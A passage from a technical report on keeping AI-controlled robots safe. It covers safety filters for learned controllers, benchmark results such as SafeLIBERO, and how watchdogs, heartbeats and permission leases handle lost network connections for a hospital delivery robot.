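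Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from the edge of its permitted strip and α is 1 per second. The model commands 0.8 m/s along the corridor and 0.3 m/s towards the wall. The condition allows at most 0.2 m/s towards the wall, so the filter reduces that part of the motion and leaves the 0.8 m/s unchanged. The robot continues along the corridor while its path bends away from the wall, which a plain speed limit couldn't achieve.

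If the robot starts in a safe state and the condition holds at every moment, *h* never becomes negative. This mathematical guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands, a correct value of *h*, and a command that satisfies the condition and that the motors can carry out.

The choice of *h* and α determines whether such a command exists. With *h* equal to the distance and α set to 10 per second, the filter lets the delivery robot approach the fire door at 1.0 m/s until it is 0.1 m away. It then demands far more braking than the robot has. With α at 1, the robot starts slowing a metre away, which its brakes can manage. The designer can also build the braking calculation into the function itself:

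*h = d − 0.1v − v²/2*

Now *h* is zero when the robot has just enough room to stop, and the filter limits its acceleration before that room runs out.

Robots receive commands at intervals, so many filters use a version of the condition for separate time steps:

*h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)*

With γ = 0.1, a 30 cm margin may shrink to no less than 27 cm in one step, and with γ = 0.9 it may shrink to 3 cm. A small γ makes the filter correct early and gently, while a large γ lets the robot get close before the filter acts.

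### Predictive filters and the Simplex design

Before accepting a command, a predictive filter simulates the robot executing it for one interval, then searches for further commands that would bring the robot to a standstill without leaving the safe set. If it finds them, it accepts the command and stores the stopping plan. Otherwise, the robot executes the plan stored in the previous interval.

With an interval of 0.1 s, suppose the robot is 0.65 m from the fire door and moving at 1.0 m/s. After 0.1 s at that speed it would have 0.55 m left, and braking takes 0.5 m, so the filter accepts the command. One interval later, the same command would leave only 0.45 m, so the filter refuses it. The robot brakes according to the stored plan and stops 5 cm before the door.

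The stored plan always gives the robot a safe way to stop, even if the search for a new plan fails or takes too long. But this guarantee depends on how accurate the simulation is. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot will slide past the end of its plan. Searching for a plan in every interval also takes more computation than using the barrier condition, especially for an arm with seven joints.

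The Simplex design avoids the search by using a fixed backup controller. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which this controller can keep the robot safe. The learned controller drives as long as its next command keeps the robot inside that set. Otherwise, a small decision program gives control to the backup. On the delivery robot, the backup could brake in a straight line, and the set would contain every distance *d* and speed *v* that satisfy *0.1v + v²/2 ≤ d*.

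The backup controller does not have to be able to deliver medicines, so engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly. Returning control to the model is often the difficult part. If this happened as soon as the robot was back inside the set, the model might accelerate again at once, and the robot would move towards the door in jerks. The decision program could instead require an extra 0.2 m of room and a full second of acceptable commands before handing back control.

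For a robot driving straight at a door, all three methods can use the same braking inequality. They differ mainly in how they respond when the robot reaches the limit. A barrier function adjusts the command, a predictive filter falls back on a stopping plan, and the Simplex design switches to another controller. Each needs a safe condition to aim for, and standing still is usually safe for the delivery robot but not for a drone in the air.

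### Refuse, clamp, correct or switch

If the gate only discards a refused command, the motor drive may continue at the previous speed. The designer therefore has to specify what the motors receive instead.

| Response | What the motors receive | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | a fixed reaction, usually braking | frequent stops; the model may repeat the command |
| Clamp | the nearest value within the range | the robot may follow a different path |
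| Correct | the nearest command that satisfies the safety condition | the robot may get stuck or reach a situation unfamiliar to the model |
| Switch | commands from the backup controller | the task stops until the model regains control |

Clamping only the speed can steer the robot off its path. If the model commands 2.0 m/s with a turning rate of 1.0 radian per second, the robot follows a curve with a radius of 2 m. If the gate reduces the speed to 1.0 m/s but leaves the turning rate unchanged, the radius shrinks to 1 m and the robot may turn into a wall. The gate should halve the turning rate as well. It should refuse a command of 10 m/s and brake, because a value so far out of range suggests a fault and the rest of the command is probably wrong too.

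A corrected command has to pass the envelope check again, because a filter that steers around a bed could push the robot into the bay of room 12, which is outside the envelope. The designer can prevent this by adding the edges of the approved regions to the filter's boundaries.

If a bed blocks the whole corridor, the filter slows the robot to a stop in front of it. The model may keep commanding 1.0 m/s, and the filter will keep reducing it to zero. This deadlock satisfies every safety condition, but the medicines don't arrive. The deadlock can also occur when there is a way round, because the smallest change to a command that points straight at an obstacle is often to slow down.

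The gate therefore needs a measure of progress. For example, it could request a new plan if the robot has moved less than 10 cm in ten seconds. After several attempts, it could put the robot into an approved exit state. This limit on attempts would also end loops like those in ROSClaw, where some models kept repeating a blocked command.

### Checking an action chunk

The gate can check each command in an action chunk just before it goes to the motors, or check the whole chunk when it arrives. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s towards the fire door, 1.3 m away, and a chunk contains five commands to continue at that speed for 0.2 s each. After each command, the robot would be 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 m from the door, respectively. Since it needs 0.6 m to stop, the fourth command is the first unsafe one.

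If the interlock checked each command separately, it would pass the first three and make the robot brake at 0.7 m. Checking the whole chunk reveals the problem 0.6 s earlier, so the robot can stop with a deceleration of about 0.4 m/s², half of what it would otherwise need. The gentler stop is useful if the robot is carrying open cups.

After this check, the gate still has to inspect each command on its way to the motors. If it refuses one, it should discard the rest of the chunk too, because the later commands depend on the robot having carried out the earlier ones. Suppose a chunk steers the robot left around a trolley and then right again. If the gate blocked only the left turn, the robot could hit the trolley.

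*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a barrier function to a whole chunk. The filter includes a slack variable, which lets the solution violate the safety condition by some amount in exchange for a penalty. The calculation therefore always has an answer, but that answer may be unsafe. An interlock should treat any nonzero slack on a hard limit as a reason to stop. In a demonstration on a real robot, the arm knocked over a bottle without the filter and went round it with the filter, but one demonstration can't establish how reliably the filter works.

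Another option is a learned verifier. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a chunk is likely to succeed safely. If the score is too low, the model generates another chunk, up to a limited number of attempts. In simulation, the underlying model's average task success rate rose from 30.8% to 37.6%.

This can improve a model, but it is a poor final safeguard. Sun and colleagues report that the verifier passed 2% of invalid chunks. If a robot received two chunks a second and one in a hundred was invalid, the verifier would pass about 1.4 invalid chunks an hour. Each check takes 184 milliseconds, during which the delivery robot would travel 18 cm. The verifier also learned what counts as safe from examples, so it offers no guarantee for a scene unlike them.

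### AEGIS, a filter for robot arms

A robot arm has to touch some objects and avoid others, so its filter must distinguish between them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS that does this using camera images.

Before the arm moves, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene. It names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". An object detector finds the carton in the picture, and depth cameras provide points on its surface. Software removes outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper. The barrier function *h* is a signed distance that is positive when the two ellipsoids are apart, and the filter changes the model's command only if the command violates the condition on *h*. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth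 of the time the model needs.

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 16 simulated household tasks with obstacles, such as wine bottles and storage boxes, added either next to the target object or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, and counted a collision whenever an obstacle moved.

| Gripper motion | Collision-free without the filter | Collision-free with AEGIS |
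|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |

With a gripper that couldn't rotate, the filter also raised task success, from 50.9% to 68.1%. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then made the task impossible by falling onto the target or blocking access to it.

More than a fifth of the filtered episodes contained a collision, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system selects the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. But the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector marked the wrong area. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which could include points on the neck of a bottle. Some collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

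The filter can't detect these errors itself. Since *h* measures the distance between two ellipsoids, it can stay positive while the gripper pushes against the bottle. This is a silent failure in Or's sense, and a recording of *h* would show nothing wrong.

A revised version of the paper adds a trial on a real arm but reports it only through videos. All the collision rates come from simulation.

### How much of the problem is perception?

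*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) tested a different filter on the same benchmark and took the obstacle positions directly from the simulator. The robot therefore couldn't choose the wrong object or misjudge an obstacle's position, but it still collided in 17% of episodes.

Their method corrects a chunk while the model is generating it. The π0.5 model uses flow matching, which begins with random numbers and turns them into a chunk of ten actions through ten rounds of refinement. After each round, English and colleagues' software adds up the commanded velocities to predict where the gripper would be after every action:

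*p(i) = p(0) + Δt × (a(1) + … + a(i))*

It then checks the barrier condition between each position and the next. If any step violates the condition, the software calculates the smallest correction to the whole chunk and adds it before the next round. The model continues from the corrected version, so it can adapt the other actions. A filter that acts only when the gripper is close to the obstacle has to make a larger change, and the model cannot adjust the rest of the chunk to fit that change.

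| SafeLIBERO result | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free episodes | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Completed tasks | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Completed long tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Average number of time steps | 278 | 262 | 300 |

The comparison favours the new method, because AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. This advantage may explain the entire gain of 5 percentage points in collision-free episodes, but the much larger gain on long tasks is harder to explain that way. The arm passes the obstacles several times in these tasks, and English and colleagues suggest that repeated late corrections push the arm further from the situations in its training data.

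The remaining collisions suggest the geometry is itself a serious problem. English and colleagues represent each obstacle as a sphere and protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something. In one task, their arm avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. They think their approximate shapes underestimated the clearance some objects need.

Making the shapes larger creates the opposite problem. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that an ellipsoid around a hollow object also fills the hollow, so the filter could refuse every command that would put something in an open basket. A filter that covers only the gripper also does not protect a held object, so a long spoon could hit a bottle that the gripper avoids. *VLPSA* proposes a filter that covers the whole arm and the held object.

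Software that corrects a chunk during generation is also not independent of the model, because it runs inside the model's generation process. It is better treated as an improvement to the learned controller, with a separate interlock still checking each command at the motors.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, before the arm starts, because its vision-language model is too slow to run with every command. If someone then moves the obstacle, the filter still keeps the arm away only from the obstacle's original position.

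Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, replaced the slow step with information from inside the vision-language-action model. Such models contain many attention heads, components that determine how strongly one part of the input influences another. In π0.5, the researchers found a head that concentrated on the object the arm was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. If no object clearly receives the most attention, the filter exempts none. A tracker updates the objects' positions at every step. If no safe command exists, the robot makes an emergency stop.

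They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO that each took 1.5 s to travel between two points. For comparison, they built a filter that receives the obstacle's exact starting position and never updates it. The table averages the collision rates over the four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 77% | 76% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 18% | 24% | 71% |
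| KNOWS | 24% | 31% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was almost useless. KNOWS reduced collisions by 44 percentage points compared with the fixed filter and raised the share of tasks the arm completed without a collision from 26% to 56%. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than the fixed filter, but the fixed filter had exact positions from the simulator.

All the tests ran in simulation. The filter takes 49.3 milliseconds on average, and at 20 commands a second it has only 50 for each command, so some cycles would probably run over. The researchers used two powerful graphics cards, one for the model and one for the filter and the simulation. They describe their version of the barrier function as a practical margin, without the formal guarantee.

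Using the model's own attention has another drawback. The filter exempts whatever the model is about to grasp, so if the model reaches for a glass instead of the cup it was told to fetch, the filter may stop protecting the glass. In a separate analysis of 80 episodes, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct object was usually weaker in episodes that later failed. Attention could therefore be a useful warning signal, but the filter's information also tends to be worst when the model is doing badly.

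A filter can widen its margin as its last position measurement ages. If the robot last measured a person's position 0.5 s ago and the person may walk at 1.2 m/s, the margin has to grow by 0.6 m. The filter can shrink it again after a new measurement. Without this adjustment, a filter with a slow camera would use old positions as if they were current.

### What a correction does to the learned controller

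A correction can keep the arm safe and still make the task fail. The model learned from demonstrations in which the arm followed a fairly direct path. If the filter pushes the arm far off such a path, the next camera image may look unlike anything in those demonstrations. The model's next command is then less reliable, which may lead to another correction.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real Franka arm, using a filter that follows AEGIS's design. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and ran each combination 20 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm completed the task.

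| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths without a blocking obstacle, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways round an obstacle, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, even when it completed the task. With the filter, it had no collisions in 240 runs, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. But with the filter on, π0.5 with ordinary training almost never finished the task. A factory that added this filter to an existing robot would have a safe machine that got very little done, and its staff would be tempted to switch the filter off.

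More varied training data solved most of the problem. Each version of a model learned from 200 demonstrations, so their number doesn't explain the improvement. For the third row of the table, the demonstrators took curved or sideways paths although nothing blocked the direct one. The model learned to finish the task from more positions, including some that the filter later pushed the robot into.

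The filter was still needed with the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs, depending on the type of demonstration. With unfamiliar obstacles, this fell to 35% to 50%. With the filter on, there were no collisions in either case.

These are the strongest hardware results among the filters for learned controllers discussed here, but most of the scenes had only one obstacle on an otherwise manageable table. That probably made it easier to find the right object than in SafeLIBERO, where the same kind of filter failed to prevent many collisions. The guarantee depends on the camera, and the filter covers only the gripper.

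Huang and colleagues also discuss path-consistent braking, which slows the robot along its planned path without pushing it to one side. This keeps the robot in places covered by the model's training, but it can't get the robot round an obstacle that blocks the path, so an arm with a bottle permanently in its way would never finish its task. For the delivery robot, slowing down is probably the better first response, because people in a corridor usually move on and a nurse can push a bed aside.

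## How does the robot detect that its connection is lost?

The gate on the delivery robot can check only the commands that arrive. If the edge server crashes, the commands stop, and a motor drive that holds its last target speed will keep the robot moving down the corridor. The robot therefore has to react to missing messages. This is difficult because a single dropped message and a complete network failure look the same for the first tenth of a second.

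The robot also depends on several links, and each loss removes something different.

| Lost link | What the robot no longer has | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the learned controller | new speeds and directions | remote stop, position, stored envelope |
| Heartbeat from the supervisor's computer | assurance that a remote stop would arrive | obstacle detection on the robot, perhaps new commands |
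| Server that issues permissions | news that the pharmacist has withdrawn the mission | checks against the stored envelope |
| Positioning signals | a reliable position | the machine speed limit, obstacle detection |

On the delivery robot, the first three links share the hospital's wireless network, so a broken radio cuts all three at once. They can also fail separately. If the learned controller hangs, for example, another program on the same server may keep sending heartbeats, and a robot that monitors only heartbeats would treat the connection as healthy.

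*Towards Future Industrial Connectivity* (Arendt, Böcker and colleagues, 2025) describes five driverless vehicles that carry parts through a Miele washing machine factory. A central computer sends them from waypoint to waypoint. Each vehicle runs two separate checks, and it stops if its heartbeat message doesn't come back within one second or if permission to continue to the next waypoint doesn't arrive in time. The vehicles detect obstacles with their own sensors, which don't need the network.

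Lost positioning is harder to detect because the robot's software usually keeps producing a position. A satellite receiver may use reflected signals, and a robot indoors may keep estimating its position from how its wheels turn. If that estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, then after 5 m without a floor marker the error could reach 0.1 m, the entire margin that the gate allows for. The robot therefore needs a limit on the distance travelled since its last marker, as well as any limit on time.

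### Heartbeats and watchdogs

The supervisor's computer sends the delivery robot a heartbeat every 0.1 s. A watchdog timer on the robot restarts from zero whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches its limit, it triggers a preset reaction, such as braking. The watchdog has to run on the robot because a stop command sent over the network would not arrive if the connection were lost.

Numbering the heartbeats lets the robot detect missing and repeated ones. If it receives numbers 41, 42 and 44, the network has lost or delayed number 43. A second 42 is a repeat, and the robot should not let it reset the watchdog.

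But sequence numbers don't reveal a constant delay. If a congested network holds every message for two seconds and then delivers them all in order, the robot still receives ten heartbeats a second, so the watchdog never trips. A stop command would also arrive two seconds late, after the robot had travelled another 2 m.

A timestamp in each message shows how long the message took to arrive if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. According to DroneDeploy's *clock synchronisation*, the company's software, which links drones and robots to a cloud service, rejects commands that require synchronised clocks when the robot's clock doesn't match the cloud's. The software recalculates the difference only every six hours, so the stored difference is wrong if the robot's clock changes in between.

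The robot's clock doesn't need to match the server's if the robot sends the server a fresh random number and times the answer. Only an answer containing that number resets the watchdog. The robot measures the whole round trip on its own clock, so it detects a two-second delay even if the server's clock is wrong by an hour.

### The black channel

Under the "black channel" principle, the programs at both ends of a connection assume that the network may do anything to a message, and they check for each kind of fault themselves. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) explains that the network itself then needs no safety validation. This is useful in a hospital, where an engineer can test a safety controller thoroughly but can't prove that the Wi-Fi will deliver every message in time.

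| Network fault | Check at the receiving end |
|---|---|
| Loss | sequence number, watchdog |
| Delay | timestamp or timed answer |
| Repetition or wrong order | sequence number |
| Corruption | checksum |
| Message meant for another device | sender and receiver identity |

The principle makes network faults safe, but it doesn't make them less frequent. Every fault that lasts too long stops the robot, so a robot on a poor network is often stationary.

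These checks guard only against accidents. Protection against an intruder requires cryptography, which takes time and adds bytes to every message. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured the added time and bytes on a chain from a wireless sensor to an industrial controller. Over private 5G, a message without safety checks took 15.4 milliseconds on average. The safety protocol raised this to 27.0 milliseconds, mainly because it waits for an answer, and the strongest cryptographic setting raised it only to 30.9.

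The extra bytes were a bigger problem. Each track of the sensor's radio link (one of its parallel transmission schedules) could serve eight devices without safety checks, four with them, and two when the messages also carried an authentication code. A designer who authenticates every heartbeat may therefore run out of radio capacity long before running out of time.

PROFIsafe is a widely used protocol built on the black channel principle. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, used it over Wi-Fi to connect a walking robot to a safety controller. Messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog limit was at most 192 milliseconds. The researchers broke the connection by switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired network behind the access point, or stopping the safety controller.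 They tested each failure three times, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter. The researchers haven't yet measured how often the watchdog trips without a real failure.

They put the longest response to a stop demand at about 1.1 s, which matches the sum of their figures if the message takes its normal 39 milliseconds. But if the link fails just as someone presses the stop button, the robot starts to stop only when the watchdog trips. Replacing the 39 milliseconds with 192 brings the total to almost 1.3 s. Anyone calculating a safe distance from the robot should use the longer time.

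### How long to wait

A short watchdog limit makes the robot stop for harmless gaps, and a long one lets it drive further without a connection. Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats and each loss is independent of the others. The probability that three particular heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million. The robot expects 36,000 heartbeats an hour, so a watchdog that trips after three misses gives about

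*36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 false trips an hour*

With five misses, the figure is 36,000 × 0.01⁵, or 0.0000036.

| Watchdog trips after | False trips, if losses are independent | Distance from link failure to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misses (0.3 s) | one in 28 hours | 0.9 m |
| 5 misses (0.5 s) | one in 280,000 hours | 1.1 m |

The distances assume that the link fails just after a heartbeat, while the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, and include the 0.6 m it needs to stop. Waiting for two more heartbeats adds 0.2 m and reduces false trips from about one a day to one in 32 years. The robot's own scanner still works during that time, so the extra 0.2 m matters mainly when only the person at the remote stop button can see the danger.

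Other machines have to stop sooner. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes control panels that workers carry around a factory. The panel sends a signal every 4 to 8 milliseconds to confirm the connection, and the machine typically stops after less than 30 milliseconds without one. Such a machine would make an emergency stop during a network delay that the delivery robot would easily tolerate.

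### Why losses come in groups

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that heartbeats are lost independently, which is rarely true for a moving robot. When the robot leaves the range of one Wi-Fi access point, it has to connect to another, which is called a handover. Suppose this happens twice an hour and interrupts the connection for 0.4 s each time, so that four heartbeats in a row are lost. These handovers trip the three-miss watchdog twice an hour but never trip the five-miss watchdog.

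Those two handovers drop 8 of 36,000 heartbeats, or 0.02%. The average loss rate is about 45 times lower than in the first calculation, yet the three-miss watchdog trips more than 50 times as often. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing the limit.

Packet losses also come in groups when the devices are stationary. In *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks*, Cena, Scanzio and Valenzano (2022) sent ten packets a second, the same rate as the delivery robot's heartbeat, between fixed devices in a laboratory. In one weekday test in which the network did not resend lost packets, one channel lost about 1.1% of the day's 864,000 packets. The table compares the measured runs of consecutive losses with the runs expected if each loss were independent.

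| Run of lost packets | Expected, if losses were independent | Measured in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 1 a day | 54 |
| 5 or more | about 1 in 19 years | 1 |

A three-miss watchdog would have tripped 54 times that day, compared with once for a five-miss watchdog. The longer limit still helped a great deal, but far less than calculated.

Cena and colleagues also sent a copy of every packet over a second Wi-Fi channel. Both copies were lost only 148 times that day and never twice in a row, so neither watchdog would have tripped. A second channel can thus prevent false trips without making the robot wait longer. Both copies were lost about three times as often as expected for independent channels. The researchers traced this to interference between the two antennas, which were about 5 cm apart. When they moved one channel to another frequency band, the results closely matched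 those expected for independent channels.

Wi-Fi normally resends a packet until the receiver acknowledges it, which turns most losses into delays. Cena and colleagues ran a six-day test with resending switched on, again at ten packets a second, in a factory with many robotic cells. A single channel lost almost no packets, but one packet in 10,000 took longer than 0.447 s, and the slowest took 2.9 s. That is one such delay every 17 minutes on average, although late packets probably came in groups too. With both channels, no packet took longer than 0.062 s. The equipment dates from about 2016, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current networks.

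### Measured outages on Wi-Fi and 5G

Handovers are still a problem with more recent equipment. For *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Enterprise Wi-Fi for IIoT Applications Requiring Mobility*, Fink, Mogensen and colleagues (2021) drove a mobile robot between three Wi-Fi 6 access points. They estimated that a handover with ordinary settings disturbed the connection for about 520 milliseconds, including the search for a new access point. If no heartbeat got through in that time, even the five-miss watchdog would trip. They chose a route that produced many handovers, one every two minutes, so the robot would stop 30 times an hour if every handover tripped the watchdog. The real number would probably be lower, because some messages can get through during the search.

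Much of the delay comes from searching channels that no access point uses. Fink and colleagues cut the number of channels searched from 38 to 3, which considerably reduced the longest delays. However, the same group reports in *Radio-Aware Multi-Connectivity Solutions* (2022) that delays in industrial Wi-Fi can exceed 100 milliseconds at least 0.1% of the time, even with optimised handovers. *Multi-Link Operation and Wireless Digital Twin to Support Enhanced Roaming* (2024) puts the longest Wi-Fi interruptions during a handover at a few seconds.

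Private 5G avoids one cause of long delays on Wi-Fi, where devices compete for the channel and wait a random time after a collision. A 5G base station assigns each device its turn to transmit. Beuster and colleagues measured the effect with their strongest security setting.

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
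| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

5G was almost six times slower than Wi-Fi on average, but its longest delay was shorter, and the longest delay matters more for a watchdog. A watchdog with a limit of 70 milliseconds would have tripped on Wi-Fi but not on 5G. With the delivery robot's limit of 300 milliseconds, it would not have tripped on either.

These results come from stationary equipment and only 10,000 cycles per setting. At the sensor's 50-millisecond interval, that is about eight minutes, too short to find an outage that happens once an hour. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports an average round trip of 20.4 milliseconds over 20 hours on a private 5G network. The longest observed delay between triggering a safety device and the controller's response was 113.5 milliseconds. But the 20-hour run contains only about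 one measurement a second, so it could have missed a 0.4-second outage between measurements.

Arendt and colleagues compared 5G with the Miele factory's Wi-Fi 6 on moving vehicles in normal production, and report that 5G was 75% more reliable. But they had installed more 5G antennas than necessary along the vehicles' route to ensure good coverage, so part of the advantage may come from the extra antennas.

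The hospital should therefore measure its network by driving the robot along its real routes for several days and recording every gap between heartbeats. If the longest ordinary gap is 0.4 s, a limit of 0.5 s makes sense. If it is 3 s, a limit longer than that would let the robot drive 3 m with no working remote stop, so improving the network would be better. The robot can also choose where it switches between access points. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) suggests triggering these handovers at a safe moment or in a safe area, or fitting two radios so that one connects before the other disconnects. The delivery robot could switch while it waits in a bay, for example.

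### Leases and late withdrawals

A half-second watchdog suits the remote stop button, but mission approval doesn't need such constant contact, because the robot stores the signed envelope and can check it offline. However, the robot can't receive a withdrawal while it is offline. If the pharmacist cancels the delivery at 14:10 while the robot has no connection, the envelope will still pass every check on the robot until it expires at 14:30.

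A lease is a permission that lapses after a set time unless the server renews it. While the mission remains approved, the robot regularly requests renewals and the server signs them. When the pharmacist withdraws the approval, the server sends a cancellation and stops renewing the lease. The cancellation takes effect at once if the link works; otherwise, the robot can continue only until the lease runs out.

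With a lease of length *L* and a renewal every *R* seconds, the limits are

*longest delay of a withdrawal = L*

*longest outage that never stops the robot = L − R*

The second limit is shorter because an outage may begin just before a renewal, when the lease has already run for *R* seconds. The table uses three renewals per lease and a speed of 1.0 m/s.

| Lease | Renewal every | Outage that never stops the robot | Driving possible after a withdrawal |
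|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 m |
| 60 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 m |
| 30 min | 10 min | 20 min | the whole mission |

The bay of room 14 is about 31 m from the pharmacy, so with a 60-second lease the robot could reach it and deliver the box after the pharmacist had cancelled. A 3-second lease would prevent this, but a slow handover could stop the robot in the corridor. An envelope without a lease behaves like the last row, because its own time window is the only limit.

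More frequent renewals ease the trade-off a little. If the robot renews a 60-second lease every 5 seconds instead of every 20, it can survive an outage of 55 seconds instead of 40, and the maximum delay before a withdrawal takes effect stays the same. Surviving much longer outages requires a longer lease, which increases that delay.

The hospital can do better by giving different actions different leases. Driving along the corridor does little harm even if the order has been cancelled, so the lease for driving could last 60 seconds. Opening the lid releases the medicines, so it could require a lease renewed within the last 3 seconds. During an outage, a robot with a cancelled order might still drive to room 14, but the lid would stay closed.

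The robot should count the lease from when it requested the renewal. If it counted from when the answer arrived, a 20-second network delay would extend the permission by 20 seconds. Each renewal must also contain the number of the request it answers, which prevents old renewals from being replayed. Even then, an intruder who jams the radio can delay the withdrawal of permission by up to the length of the lease.

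### Check-ins and leases on Spot

Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has both check-ins and leases. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes the check-ins. A developer lists the programs that must check in, called endpoints, and sets a time limit for each. The motors may have power only while every endpoint has checked in within its limit and none has requested a stop.

Each reply from the robot contains a new number, and the next check-in must return that number with every bit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a program that keeps resending an old check-in can't keep the motors on. The calculation involves no secret, so a correct answer is evidence that a live program received the number, but not of who is running that program.

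The watchdog's usefulness depends heavily on its settings. The service requires one endpoint to have a time limit of no more than 65,530 seconds, which is over 18 hours. A watchdog set to that limit would be of little practical use. The client code published by Boston Dynamics (2023) sends check-ins at intervals of one third of the time limit by default. It also lets each check-in wait for an answer for the entire limit, so a single stalled check-in can use up the time meant for three.

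By default, this code sends its check-ins from a separate program thread, so they can continue after the developer's main program has frozen. A supervisor's heartbeat can hide the same failure. Developers can add a test that runs before each check-in and stops the check-ins if the test fails. On the delivery robot, the test could check that the learned controller has produced a command within the last half second.

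Spot's motion commands have their own time limits. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the sending program fails. Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.robot_command* lists errors for commands that arrive after they have expired and for commands whose end time is too far in the future. The time limits protect against a lost command stream even if the check-ins continue.

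Spot's leases have a different purpose from the expiring permissions described above. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a lease shows which program currently controls the robot, such as an operator's tablet or a navigation program. The lease's owner must keep sending signals to keep it. If the signals stop, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may take control. If none does and the owner reconnects, the lease becomes "fresh" again and the owner carries on. An expired mission permission should instead stay expired until the server grants a new one. Spot's lease also contains no approved places, speeds or times, so it can't show whether anyone approved the delivery.

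Boston Dynamics' newer *Keepalive Service* comes closer. It lets a program define a policy with timed actions, such as a controlled stop if no check-in arrives for 60 seconds. If the hospital's permission server were the only program that checked in to this policy, the policy would work much like a 60-second lease. But programs can add or remove policies at any time, and the robot can operate without any policy and, since software version 3.3, without emergency-stop check-ins. A hospital using Spot would therefore have to confirm before each mission that the policy is in place, and prevent the learned controller's software from removing it.

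## What should the robot do after losing the connection, and how does it regain its permissions?

If the delivery robot brakes when its watchdog trips, it may stop in a dangerous place. It stops within 0.6 m, which does little harm in a wide corridor but blocks an escape route if the robot is in a fire doorway, and nobody can move it remotely because the connection is down. Driverless cars have similarly held up emergency crews by stopping as designed.

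An exit state is the approved condition a robot brings itself into when it loses permission to continue. The right exit state depends on the situation a sudden stop would create. A stop can leave the robot held by its motors, held by its brakes or not held at all, and it can interrupt a job halfway through.

| Machine | What a sudden stop can leave behind | A better exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a fire exit | a blocked escape route | parked in an approved bay with the brakes on |
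| Arm holding a load | a load hanging over a workplace, or falling onto it | load on a table, or held securely with the brakes on |
| Surgical tool in tissue | a needle inside the patient and an unfinished cut | cutting current off, arm still, surgeon in charge |
| Drone in flight | a falling drone, or a hovering one with a shrinking battery | on the ground at an approved place |
| Two-legged robot | a falling robot, if the stop cuts the power | sitting or kneeling, with the power off |

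The safest response to a lost connection can depend on small differences in hardware. A vacuum gripper drops its load when the pump loses power, while a gripper that closes by spring force keeps holding it. Pulling back a surgical tool is risky because it can cut on the way out. Holding still is usually better if a surgeon is present, as in the nephrectomy experiments, where the robot worked under human supervision.

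### Robots that fall without power

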